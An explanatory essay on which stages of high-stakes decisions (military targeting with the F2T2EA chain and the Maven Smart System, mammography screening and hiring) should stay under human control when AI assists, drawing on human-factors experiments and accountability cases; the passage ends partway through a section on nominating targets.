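# Which Stages of a High-Stakes Decision Must Stay Human When AI Assists

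## How is a high-stakes decision divided into stages, and what does it mean for one to stay human?

Armed forces, hospitals and employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make high-stakes decisions. Programs search drone video for vehicles to attack, mark suspicious areas on breast X-rays and rank job applicants. Nearly all these organisations say that a human stays in control. It is hard to tell what this means, because such a decision consists of several smaller ones, and a person can make the last without taking part in the others. Someone sets the goal, people or programs gather information and list the possibilities, and somebody may check the list. The last step, which people usually call "the decision", comes when a commander approves a strike, a clinic calls a patient back or a manager makes an offer.

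A decision pipeline is the whole sequence of stages, from setting a goal to judging the result. Much of the AI in these pipelines consists of decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military find and rank targets. Military targeting is a good place to begin because few professions have written down their pipelines in as much detail as the armed forces.

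### The six steps of a strike

When a target turns up at short notice, such as a ballistic missile launcher mounted on a truck, American forces divide the attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is abbreviated as F2T2EA and colloquially called the "kill chain". The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for joint targeting, describes it in detail.

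In the find step, a sensor detects an object and analysts decide whether it deserves a closer look. They can discard it, enter it on the no-strike list of protected people and places, hand it to the planners who prepare attacks days ahead, or keep it as a potential target. If they cannot identify it, the search continues. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, tells commanders not to send out sensors without an idea of what the sensors may collect, so someone has decided beforehand what kinds of objects are of interest.

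Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Staff turn more sensors on the truck until they have "positive identification", which is based on how the truck looks, what signals it gives off, and whether it answers a friend-or-foe query. They also need a location precise enough for a weapon and an estimate of how long the truck will stay within reach.

Tracking means keeping the launcher in view while the rest of the process continues. The decisions at this stage are about sensors, mainly which ones to take away from other work. If the truck drives into a tunnel and the staff lose track of it, they return to the fix stage and perhaps to the find stage.

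Most of the judgement happens in the target step. Staff check that the launcher meets the commander's criteria, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack, and that it is not on any list of restricted targets. They estimate the harm to civilians, match the available weapons to the effect they want, draw up options and recommend one. Someone with the authority then approves the attack. According to the U.S. Air Force, this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

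Engaging means carrying out that decision. The order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it, while somebody keeps checking the object's identity in case something has changed.

The Assess stage is a first check of whether the weapon hit and roughly how much damage it did. A confirmed miss may be enough to justify a second attack. Otherwise, the Joint Chiefs of Staff generally want a slower, fuller assessment before anyone recommends attacking again.

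The approval is an output of the target step, and the engage step begins only once that approval exists, even though "engage" sounds like the moment of decision. The pilot or drone operator who releases the weapon may be carrying out a choice that somebody else made, based on information the operator has not seen.

### What happens before anyone looks for a target

F2T2EA is one part of a larger process, the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases. In phase 1 the commander of the joint force sets the objectives, the priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them and the actions that forces may take against them. In phase 2 staffs study the enemy as a set of connected systems, such as air defence with its radars and airfields, and nominate and rank targets within those systems. Phase 3 covers matching weapons to targets and estimating harm to civilians. In phase 4 the commander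 approves, rejects or amends the draft list of prioritised targets, and planners assign forces to them. In phase 5 forces plan and carry out the missions, and phase 6 is the full assessment of what the missions achieved.

All of F2T2EA takes place inside phase 5. By the time anyone looks for the launcher, a commander has set the objectives and approved a target list. But F2T2EA exists partly for unexpected targets that are not on any list. The U.S. Air Force requires its operations centre staff to validate and approve those within the target step, sometimes in minutes. Even then, the staff apply criteria from phase 1.

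So F2T2EA covers only part of the decision. It leaves out goal selection, which is deciding what the pipeline is for, what counts as success and which errors are tolerable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that in a major campaign a commander may accept a higher risk to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same danger may call for slower and more detailed coordination. The same truck on the same street, with the same sensor readings, could be a lawful and approved target in one operation and a case for further discussion in another, and nothing in the six steps accounts for the difference.

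A decision can also fail because of a problem with its goal, even if all six steps go perfectly. The Joint Chiefs warn that if planners state the desired effect badly, a mission can hit the right target at the right time and still fail to achieve its objective. The Air Force similarly warns that staff absorbed in tactical detail can lose sight of what the commander wanted, and that their work then declines into "blind target servicing".

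### From four functions to six stages

The military scheme describes one kind of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a general scheme, which engineers and psychologists still use to discuss how to divide work between people and machines. It has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A program that reads mammograms, for example, might automate nearly all of the analysis and none of the implementation. Rating each function separately was an advance on rating the system as a whole, because a single rating would describe such a program poorly.

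The two schemes fit together fairly well. Find and track are mostly acquisition, fix adds analysis, target is largely selection, and engage is implementation. They also share a gap, because the four functions start with information and so take the goal for granted, just as F2T2EA does. The four-function model has no separate place for finding out afterwards whether the decision was right, which the military scheme does have. And neither gives checking a place of its own. In F2T2EA it is scattered: positive identification belongs to fix, validation against law and guidance to target, and the last check on identity to engage. Allies do not even agree on the placing. In NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting manual, Italy entered a formal reservation to say that positive identification must always wait until phase 5 only when the targeting is dynamic, which leaves room for identifying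 planned targets earlier. (NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has since replaced that edition.)

Combining the schemes and filling the gaps gives six stages. The first is goal selection. Information gathering covers find, track and most of fix. Option generation means listing the targets, diagnoses, treatments or candidates to choose from. Verification means checking a finding or recommendation before anyone relies on it. Execution means giving final approval and carrying out the chosen action. Assessment means finding out afterwards what the decision did and whether it was right. Parasuraman and colleagues' selection function is divided here between option generation, which includes drawing up the list, and execution, which includes picking from it. This division is useful because software often draws up the list while a person still makes the choice.

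The table applies the six stages to an air strike, one round of mammography screening (breast X-rays of healthy women to catch cancer early), and hiring someone for a job. The screening column describes a programme where two doctors read each set of images, which is common in Europe.

| Stage | Air strike | Mammography screening round | Filling a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal selection | The commander sets objectives, target criteria and acceptable risk to civilians (phase 1) | A health authority settles whom to invite, how often, and how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found | The employer defines the job and the qualities that count as merit |
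| Information gathering | Sensors detect, locate and follow an object (find, fix, track) | Radiographers take the images and retrieve earlier ones | Applicants send in their CVs and sit tests |
| Option generation | Staff nominate and rank targets and match weapons to them (phases 2 and 3), or draw up attack options on the spot (target) | A doctor or a program marks suspicious areas and proposes recall or all-clear | A recruiter or a program ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist |
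| Verification | Staff identify the object (fix), validate it as a target (target) and keep checking its identity (engage) | A second doctor reads the same images, and a panel settles disagreements | Interviewers question the shortlisted applicants, and someone checks references |
| Execution | An authorised person approves the attack (target), and a crew carries it out (engage) | The clinic recalls the woman for further tests or sends an all-clear letter | A manager makes an offer, and the other applicants receive rejections |
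| Assessment | Analysts estimate the damage, including damage to civilians (assess, phase 6) | The programme counts confirmed cancers, false alarms and cancers that surface between rounds | The employer looks at how the new employee performs and at whom the process turned away |

Such a table is useful for showing where people and machines fit in a decision, but much less useful for predicting how well they will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes, report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance in that setting.

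In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) raise a further objection to what engineers call MABA-MABA thinking, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker who works from such a list gives each task to whichever party seems stronger and ignores how the two affect each other. Dividing a decision into stages invites this mistake. When a program takes over the shortlist, the interviewer's job changes too, because the interviewer now meets only people the program rated highly and can't see what the others were like. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. A requirement that verification stay human therefore tells us little until we know what the person at that stage receives from the earlier ones.

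### Where the three cases differ

Military targeting is urgent because the enemy hides. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* reports that arranging artillery fire by hand once took 15 to 20 minutes or more from the first sighting, long enough for a target to move or take cover. Any check adds delay, which can mean losing the target. A screening clinic can wait until the next day for a second doctor because a tumour does not try to escape detection. Hiring is somewhere in between, since applicants have no reason to hide, but many write their CVs to please whoever or whatever will read them.

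The people affected also have very different powers in the three cases. A woman can ignore her invitation to screening, and if the clinic recalls her, the doctors need her consent before they take a tissue sample, so one of the human decisions at the execution stage is hers. An applicant has at least chosen to apply and can sometimes contest a rejection. European law gives people a "right to obtain human intervention" in decisions that an automated system has made, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review. An appeal adds a second round of verification after execution, but someone killed by a mistaken strike cannot appeal.

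Stages can repeat in all of these pipelines, and in military targeting they can also overlap or run partly in reverse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow staff to repeat the F2T2EA steps or perform them in parallel, and note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may manage all of them. The Air Force describes analysts who work partly in reverse, following recorded data from a confirmed target back to the base it came from. In screening, a recall starts a smaller pipeline within the larger one, with new images and new options. An employer who dislikes the shortlist may advertise again. A rule that a human must check the result before execution doesn't specify which pass through the pipeline it covers, and if one aircraft gets from find to engage in a few minutes, there may be very little time to check.

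Mistakes also differ in how far they can be undone. A bombing cannot be reversed, but a patient needlessly recalled after screening usually gets the all-clear after days or weeks of worry, and an employer who has rejected a good applicant can, in principle, call them back.

The civilian cases differ from the military one in what happens by default, not only in how severe the harm is. In targeting, the default is that nothing happens to the people on the ground, and a deliberate attack on them needs someone's approval, although a launcher that escapes may go on to kill people elsewhere. In screening and hiring, much of the harm comes from the default. A woman whose cancer the readers missed gets an all-clear letter. An applicant whom a program ranked two-hundredth gets a rejection, possibly without any person having opened the application. A human who approves every job offer has no contact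 with that applicant, so the safeguard that covers every planned attack covers only a small part of what a hiring pipeline does.

### Approving a decision and influencing it

Discussions of human control usually describe it in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it, so it would carry on if the supervisor fell asleep, whereas a system with a human in the loop would do nothing. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can approve or stop it.

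Phrases like "human in the loop" generally refer to execution. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine commits to keeping a human in the loop and explains that a person makes the final decision to engage. The ministry also reports that its Avengers software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time, and that automatic analysis of imagery can save analysts up to 90 per cent of their time. An officer still approves each strike, but the options presented for approval depend heavily on what the software found.

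In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) define a human as in the loop when a machine does the initial sorting of cases and a person then has "meaningful influence" over how particular cases come out. This influence must go beyond approval and can extend to override, which means rejecting the machine's recommendation. They also distinguish being in the loop from appearing to be in it. A system can look as though a person is deciding when the machine has full control, which they call skeuomorphic humanity (a skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, like the shutter click of a phone camera). It can also look fully automatic while people do the work out of sight.

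Because they want to study what happens to specific individuals, their definition leaves out people who design or train a system. That is too narrow for other purposes. Under their definition, the official who decides how suspicious a scan must be before a clinic recalls a woman has no influence over any particular case, yet that official affects more women than any single doctor who reads the scans.

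European data-protection regulators, whom Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, say that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Laws and military rules set various standards of this kind. That person also needs information, as a naval accident that Crootof and colleagues recount shows. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain distrusted a new, error-prone navigation system and had put it in manual mode, which seemed to give people control. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let different helmsmen transfer the steering to one another without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed.

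A person's influence over a decision also depends on how much time they have. A well-informed officer with a few seconds may have no more influence than a poorly informed one with an hour. The U.S. Air Force sensibly wants the authority to engage to go to whichever command post has the best information, but it acknowledges that making decisions faster leaves less time for coordination and raises the risk of harm to civilians and friendly troops.

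A useful test is whether the person would have had the means to notice and the power to act if the machine had been wrong in this case. Counting approvals cannot show this, because a reviewer who has accepted every recommendation for a year may have supervised an excellent system or may have stopped reading the recommendations.

### Reasons for wanting a person there

How much influence a person needs over a decision depends on why they are involved. Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons a regulator might want a human in the loop, and observe that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. A few, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with the quality of the decision. Four others come up constantly in arguments about weapons, medicine and hiring, and they support keeping different stages human.

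The most familiar reason to keep a person involved is that people catch errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish plain factual mistakes, answers that are right in general but wrong for the case at hand, and bias, where a result fits the data but violates social values. The obvious stage for a person to catch the first two is verification, where they see the individual image or application. Bias is harder to catch there, because a recruiter who looks at one rejected woman cannot tell whether the program marks women down. That requires comparing many cases, which happens in assessment. If the bias comes from how the employer defined merit, it has to be corrected in goal selection.

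People also want someone to be answerable, so organisations tend to have a named person give final approval at the execution stage. But that person may have had little to do with what went wrong. After the *McCain* collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system faced any known consequences. The Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. When two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight control, and regulators found that the company had misled them about it. If accountability is meant to reach the people who could have prevented the harm, organisations need named people responsible for goal selection, where someone decides what the system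 must do and how well, at least as much as for execution.

Respect for the person affected is a different kind of reason to keep a human involved, because it can apply even when doing so does not improve accuracy. A job applicant may feel owed a reading by someone who can understand a career gap and explain a rejection. A patient may want to hear about a possible cancer from a doctor. This reason supports having a human at the stages where the affected person deals with the process directly, here the interview or the conversation after a recall. It has little bearing on who analyzes the images. A military strike involves no such meeting, so the argument has to be that someone should weigh the life at stake before approving the killing. That requires a human at the execution stage who knows enough about the target to do so.

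The last of the four reasons is the power to stop. Halting a single strike requires somebody in or on the loop at execution. Halting a whole system that has started to misfire requires somebody who can see the pattern in its results and has the authority to switch it off, and that person is more likely to work at the assessment stage than at execution. Crootof and colleagues list a related but milder reason, friction, meaning that a human may be there simply to slow things down. Friction conflicts with the purpose of the kill chain, since the Ukrainian ministry treats the time from detection to engagement as the primary measure of battlefield effectiveness. It is easier to accept in hiring, where a day's delay does little harm.

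Two of these reasons can conflict at a single stage. Suppose a program reads scans more accurately alone than with a doctor who sometimes overrides it. Taking the doctor out of verification would reduce errors, but it would also mean that no professional is answerable for each result. Crootof and colleagues think a regulator can legitimately keep the doctor in, provided the regulator knows it is accepting more errors in exchange for that answerability.

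## Does it matter at which stage the machine takes over?

For more than thirty years, engineering psychologists have studied whether the stage matters by keeping a task the same and changing which part of it a machine does. They usually compare a program that only gathers and arranges information with one that also recommends what to do. In the four-function model, this is the line between analysing information and selecting an action. Most of the experiments used simple aids and student volunteers, and nearly all predate today's AI. They can still show how people behave when a machine takes over part of their work, because that is a separate question from how good the machine is.

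### One targeting task, four kinds of help

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman ran the experiment that comes closest to military targeting. Students looked at a map of a simulated battlefield that showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*).

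The computer could help in four ways. An information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the decision to the student. The other three were decision aids: one ranked all the possible pairings by priority, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best. The researchers set the decision aids to be right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

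When the advice was right, the students chose more accurately with a decision aid than with the information aid, and the benefit grew as the advice became more specific. Reliable decision aids also made them faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. Wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time, apparently because the students had less reason to doubt it.

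The prioritised list and the information aid both showed the possible pairings. The main difference was that the list ranked them, and that was enough for its mistakes to make people perform worse. This suggests that a program that ranks job applicants should be classed as a decision aid, even if the recruiter can scroll through every name.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain the result by what the person still has to do. An information aid keeps the raw data visible and assigns no values to the options, so the person must still work out which is best. Someone with a decision aid can skip that work, and may also stop looking for options the aid left out. The two aids would differ even if nobody ever became careless, because a recommendation to attack an enemy unit depends on more than whether the report of its location is true. It also depends on how bad it would be to miss the target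 or hit the wrong one, which a program and an officer could disagree about even if they agreed on every fact.

Decision aids can still improve accuracy on average. If an aid is right in 80 per cent of cases, switching to it from an information aid raises average accuracy as long as the loss when it is wrong is less than four times the gain when it is right. At 99 per cent reliability, the loss could be up to 99 times the gain. So if all errors count equally, a very reliable decision aid will nearly always be the better choice. The argument against using one has to be that some of its rare errors are far worse than the common ones they replace.

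Two other experiments found similar results. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury gave people an air-defence task with an imperfect aid. The aid's errors hurt their performance more when it recommended how to identify an aircraft than when it only reported the aircraft's status. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), forty novices directed simulated air traffic. A computer took over one of the four functions when their workload called for it, except in a control group without automation. Participants did significantly better when the computer gathered information than when it made decisions. This result is stronger than the battlefield one, where decision aids helped most as long as they were right.

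Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information gathering and analysis very heavily, but should automate decision-making only moderately unless they can guarantee perfect reliability. No AI system that picks targets, reads scans or ranks applicants comes with that guarantee.

### Eighteen experiments together

More automation brings better results while it works and worse ones when it fails. Researchers call this general pattern the lumberjack effect, from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with a fourth researcher in 2014.

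Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two "degrees of automation". A system has a higher degree if the machine does more of a given function, takes on a later function, or takes on more functions. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed, with a tie wherever the performance difference was not statistically significant. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 when it worsens with every increase, and about 0 when there is no pattern.

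| What changes as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as the operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the system) | 11 | −0.29 |

The first result is solid. The other three are weaker, and each just reaches or narrowly misses statistical significance on a one-tailed test. Because the method uses ranks, tau measures how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much.

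The team then looked at the six experiments in which automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action. The pattern was much stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that designers who are seriously worried about people having to take over should keep those people involved in choosing and carrying out the action.

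The −0.90 figure best supports a special boundary at that point, but it comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. The two taus were −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. A boundary may well exist, but this figure isn't enough to establish it.

In the meta-analysis, "failure performance" means how well people do the job by hand when the aid stops working. AI in targeting, radiology and hiring can also fail by giving a wrong answer that looks like all the others while it keeps running. The meta-analysis classified mistakes of that kind, such as following bad advice, under loss of situation awareness. The battlefield experiment is therefore more relevant to these three fields than the larger body of results on breakdowns.

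### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Students with a few hours' training may not behave like people who have done a job for years. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect. However, the remaining study weakens the critics' case. Sarter and Schroeder tested commercial airline pilots in a full simulator, and the pilots did better with more automation when it worked and worse when it failed.

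In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and a valve failed to close during the test. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed detectably. Under the lumberjack model, the crews with the most automation should have known least about the state of the plant and coped worst with the valve failure.

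The same researchers had similar results from other studies. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes a 2002 experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable downside when something failed. However, the participants worked alone and were free to ignore the system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. In 2009 the researchers studied automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators stepping in when systems failed. They searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but they did not find the drop in performance they expected from such heavy automation.

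Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 study. It involved only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during a failure. The awareness questionnaire asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack model, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight. Finally, the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid might be expected to help a crew deal with a broken valve.

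Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the questionnaire, saying that it had picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in an earlier experiment on teamwork. The point about the valve is harder to answer, at least for the decisions considered here, because Jamieson and Skraaning's crews never had to notice that the computer was giving them a wrong instruction. Their study gives good reason to doubt that automation generally leaves experienced professionals less aware of what is going on, but very little reason to think they would catch a bad recommendation. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also used expert operators and a complex simulation, and their results supported some of the laboratory findings. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the question unsettled for real workplaces.

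### Are there really levels of automation?

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can place real work on a scale from less to more automated, partly because of a 1998 experiment. For that experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic plant scenarios by level of automation. Years later, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices had done. They compared how many controllers, protections and automatic programs were active, and for how long, with the work people did by hand. Depending on the formula, they could arrive at almost any classification.

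Practitioners have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines wrote policies defining levels of cockpit automation and then abandoned them. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer separately and in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone present had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

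Wickens (2017) defends the idea in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its use in design. But a scale doesn't help with many of the choices that shape how people and machines work together. Jamieson and Skraaning faced several of these choices while planning highly automated nuclear plants. One was whether the crew should deal with many separate automatic agents or with a single agent that represents the rest. Another was whether one operator should handle the exchanges with the machine or the whole crew should be able to follow them.

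This criticism is a bigger problem for levels than for stages. We can say that a program ranked the applicants and a recruiter chose among them without deciding whether that is level four or level six. But describing a decision by its stages still leaves out what the person at one stage receives from the previous stage.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

The experiments so far measure how people perform with different kinds of help. An organisation deciding whether to keep a person involved also needs to know whether the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, a program 90 per cent, and the doctor using the program 85 per cent, the program has helped the doctor, but the clinic would make fewer mistakes by using the program alone.

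*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people, AI and the two in combination. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations often fell below that standard at making decisions, and showed more promise at creating content, such as text. They also tended to exceed it when people alone outperformed the AI.

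That last condition deserves the most attention, because Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern has held, adding a person to the machine now improves accuracy on fewer decisions, and the reason for involving a human must more often be something else, such as having someone to answer for the result.

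The meta-analysis compares deciding tasks with creating tasks, not stages within a task, so it doesn't support the conclusion that AI should draw up the options and people should choose. A creating task can involve several stages. Someone writing a report with a chatbot, for example, may alternate between drafting, checking and choosing. The battlefield experiment, by contrast, changed the machine's part in a single task.

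A later study of medical diagnosis is more favourable to combining people and AI. Researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses by clinicians and AI models for over 2,100 realistic written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because the two make different kinds of error, which cancel out. Adding a single AI model to a group of people noticeably improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group of models.

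This does not contradict the earlier finding, because here the clinician and the program both make the diagnosis, rather than one taking over a stage from the other, and somebody combines their answers afterwards. Their errors can cancel only if the clinician's diagnosis is largely independent of the program's. A doctor who reads the program's answer first may drift towards it, and then the two will tend to be wrong about the same patients. A hospital that wants the benefit would therefore have to pay for the full human diagnosis as well as the program, and could not count on the program to save the doctor's time.

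### When one answer does everything

In the older experiments, the designers built a separate aid for each function, so it was obvious where the machine's part ended. An AI agent can search files, weigh what it finds and recommend a course of action in one reply. Jovchevski and colleagues (2026) mention security analysts who use an AI assistant to summarise intelligence reports, and people in many fields who turn to chatbots for information, guidance on decisions and help with procedures. The same tool may do all three in one conversation.

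The American missile-defence system THAAD already automated most of the gathering, analysis and selection when Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described it in 2007, but it left people in control of carrying out the action. An agent that performs those first three functions has a high degree of automation by the meta-analysis's definition, so it would probably do very well in routine cases and leave people poorly prepared when it is wrong. This prediction extrapolates from much simpler aids, which mostly displayed a list or an instruction. An agent can also give reasons and answer questions, which could make its errors easier to spot or more convincing.

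When everything arrives in one answer, an early error becomes harder to find. If an agent confuses two buildings with similar names and then reasons correctly about the wrong one, its recommendation will look sound to anyone who does not check the source. An officer with a separate map display at least has a natural point at which to notice the mistake.

The second is that asking for information alone no longer guarantees getting only information. The information aid in the battlefield experiment listed pairings and distances and attached no value to them. But a written summary has to leave things out, and those omissions can determine the decision. If an agent condenses a forty-page personnel file into five sentences, three of them about a gap in employment, the summary comes close to recommending a rejection even though it contains no explicit advice.

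So an organisation can no longer separate informing from recommending through its choice of software. It can still do so by requiring people to look at some of the underlying material and record a provisional judgement before they see the recommendation. The students with the information aid had to work out for themselves which option was best, which seems to have protected them, and this requirement would preserve that step. It would also use up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save, and time is hardest to spare in targeting.

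## What does AI do at each step of military targeting now?

American forces now carry out most of the six steps of a strike with the help of one program, the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more than the military's analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, soon took its place.

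Project Maven includes computer-vision models that recognise objects in images. Soldiers see those detections and act on them in Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System. Every American regional command uses the software, according to *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026). It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If that number doubles every six months, as Palantir says, it would reach about 80,000 by May 2026.

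Many of the public details come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The guide draws on Palantir's unpublished documentation, Pentagon demonstrations and interviews from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. These sources are well informed, but most come from people or organizations that built, bought or used the system, and demonstrations show software under favorable conditions.

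The table shows who or what does the work at each step and who accepts the result.

| Step | What produces the output | Who accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video | An analyst confirms or rejects each label |
| Fix | Software puts the detection on a map with radar, intercepted signals and documents | An analyst decides what the object is and where |
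| Track | Models follow the object from image to image | Staff decide which sensors to keep on it |
| Target | Soldiers nominate targets with the software's help, and an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike | The chain of command approves the strike |
| Engage | A user sends the order through the system | A crew or firing unit carries it out |
| Assess | Drones and other sensors show the effects | Analysts judge the damage |

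### From a box on the screen to a target

AI replaces more human work in searching images than in any other step. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Maven's models search images first. When a model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst reviews the label.

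That review covers only what the model has marked, so people make the final decision on detections but have very little influence over omissions. The analyst has a chance to notice if the model labels a school bus as a troop carrier, but if it misses a real troop carrier, no box appears and probably nobody looks at that part of the image. This is still better than having nobody watch the footage.

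The fix step needs several kinds of evidence. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources of data into Maven. Analysts used to collect such material from separate systems, sometimes as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven removes most of the gathering, analysts could check each target far more carefully. But a commander could also use the time saved to attack more targets, and the military mostly advertises gains in speed and volume.

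A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates that a correct detection does not establish a lawful target. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the model still detected the vehicle correctly, but it could not identify the people inside, and the commander had to judge who they were during the raid.

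### How accurate are the detections?

Published figures on accuracy are scarce. In a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, put the accuracy and reliability of AI in warfare at 30 to 60 per cent. She did not name the systems or tests behind the figure, so we can't use it to estimate how often Maven's boxes are wrong.

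Even a well-documented accuracy figure would need careful reading, because accuracy can mean the share of targets a model finds or the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose a stretch of desert holds 1,000 vehicles, ten of them missile launchers, and a model marks nine of the launchers and 90 ordinary trucks. It has found 90 per cent of the launchers, but about 91 per cent of its marks are wrong. A commander who fears a missile attack will care most about the first number. An analyst deciding whether to trust a particular mark needs the second, which also matters to the truck drivers because they could be attacked by mistake.

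Accuracy also changes with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers testing Maven noticed an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. An accuracy figure from a dry summer may not hold the following winter. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with stable funding, and wrote that this would enable rigorous testing and evaluation standards. For now, outsiders have little information about how accurate these systems are. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes the military's growing use of AI as subject to minimal transparency.

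### Choosing a weapon and giving the order

After an analyst accepts a detection, someone has to nominate it, or put it forward for attack. In the version of Maven that Probasco describes, algorithms help soldiers identify and choose targets, and the software then passes their request up the chain of command. Staff still have to do legal checks and set priorities.

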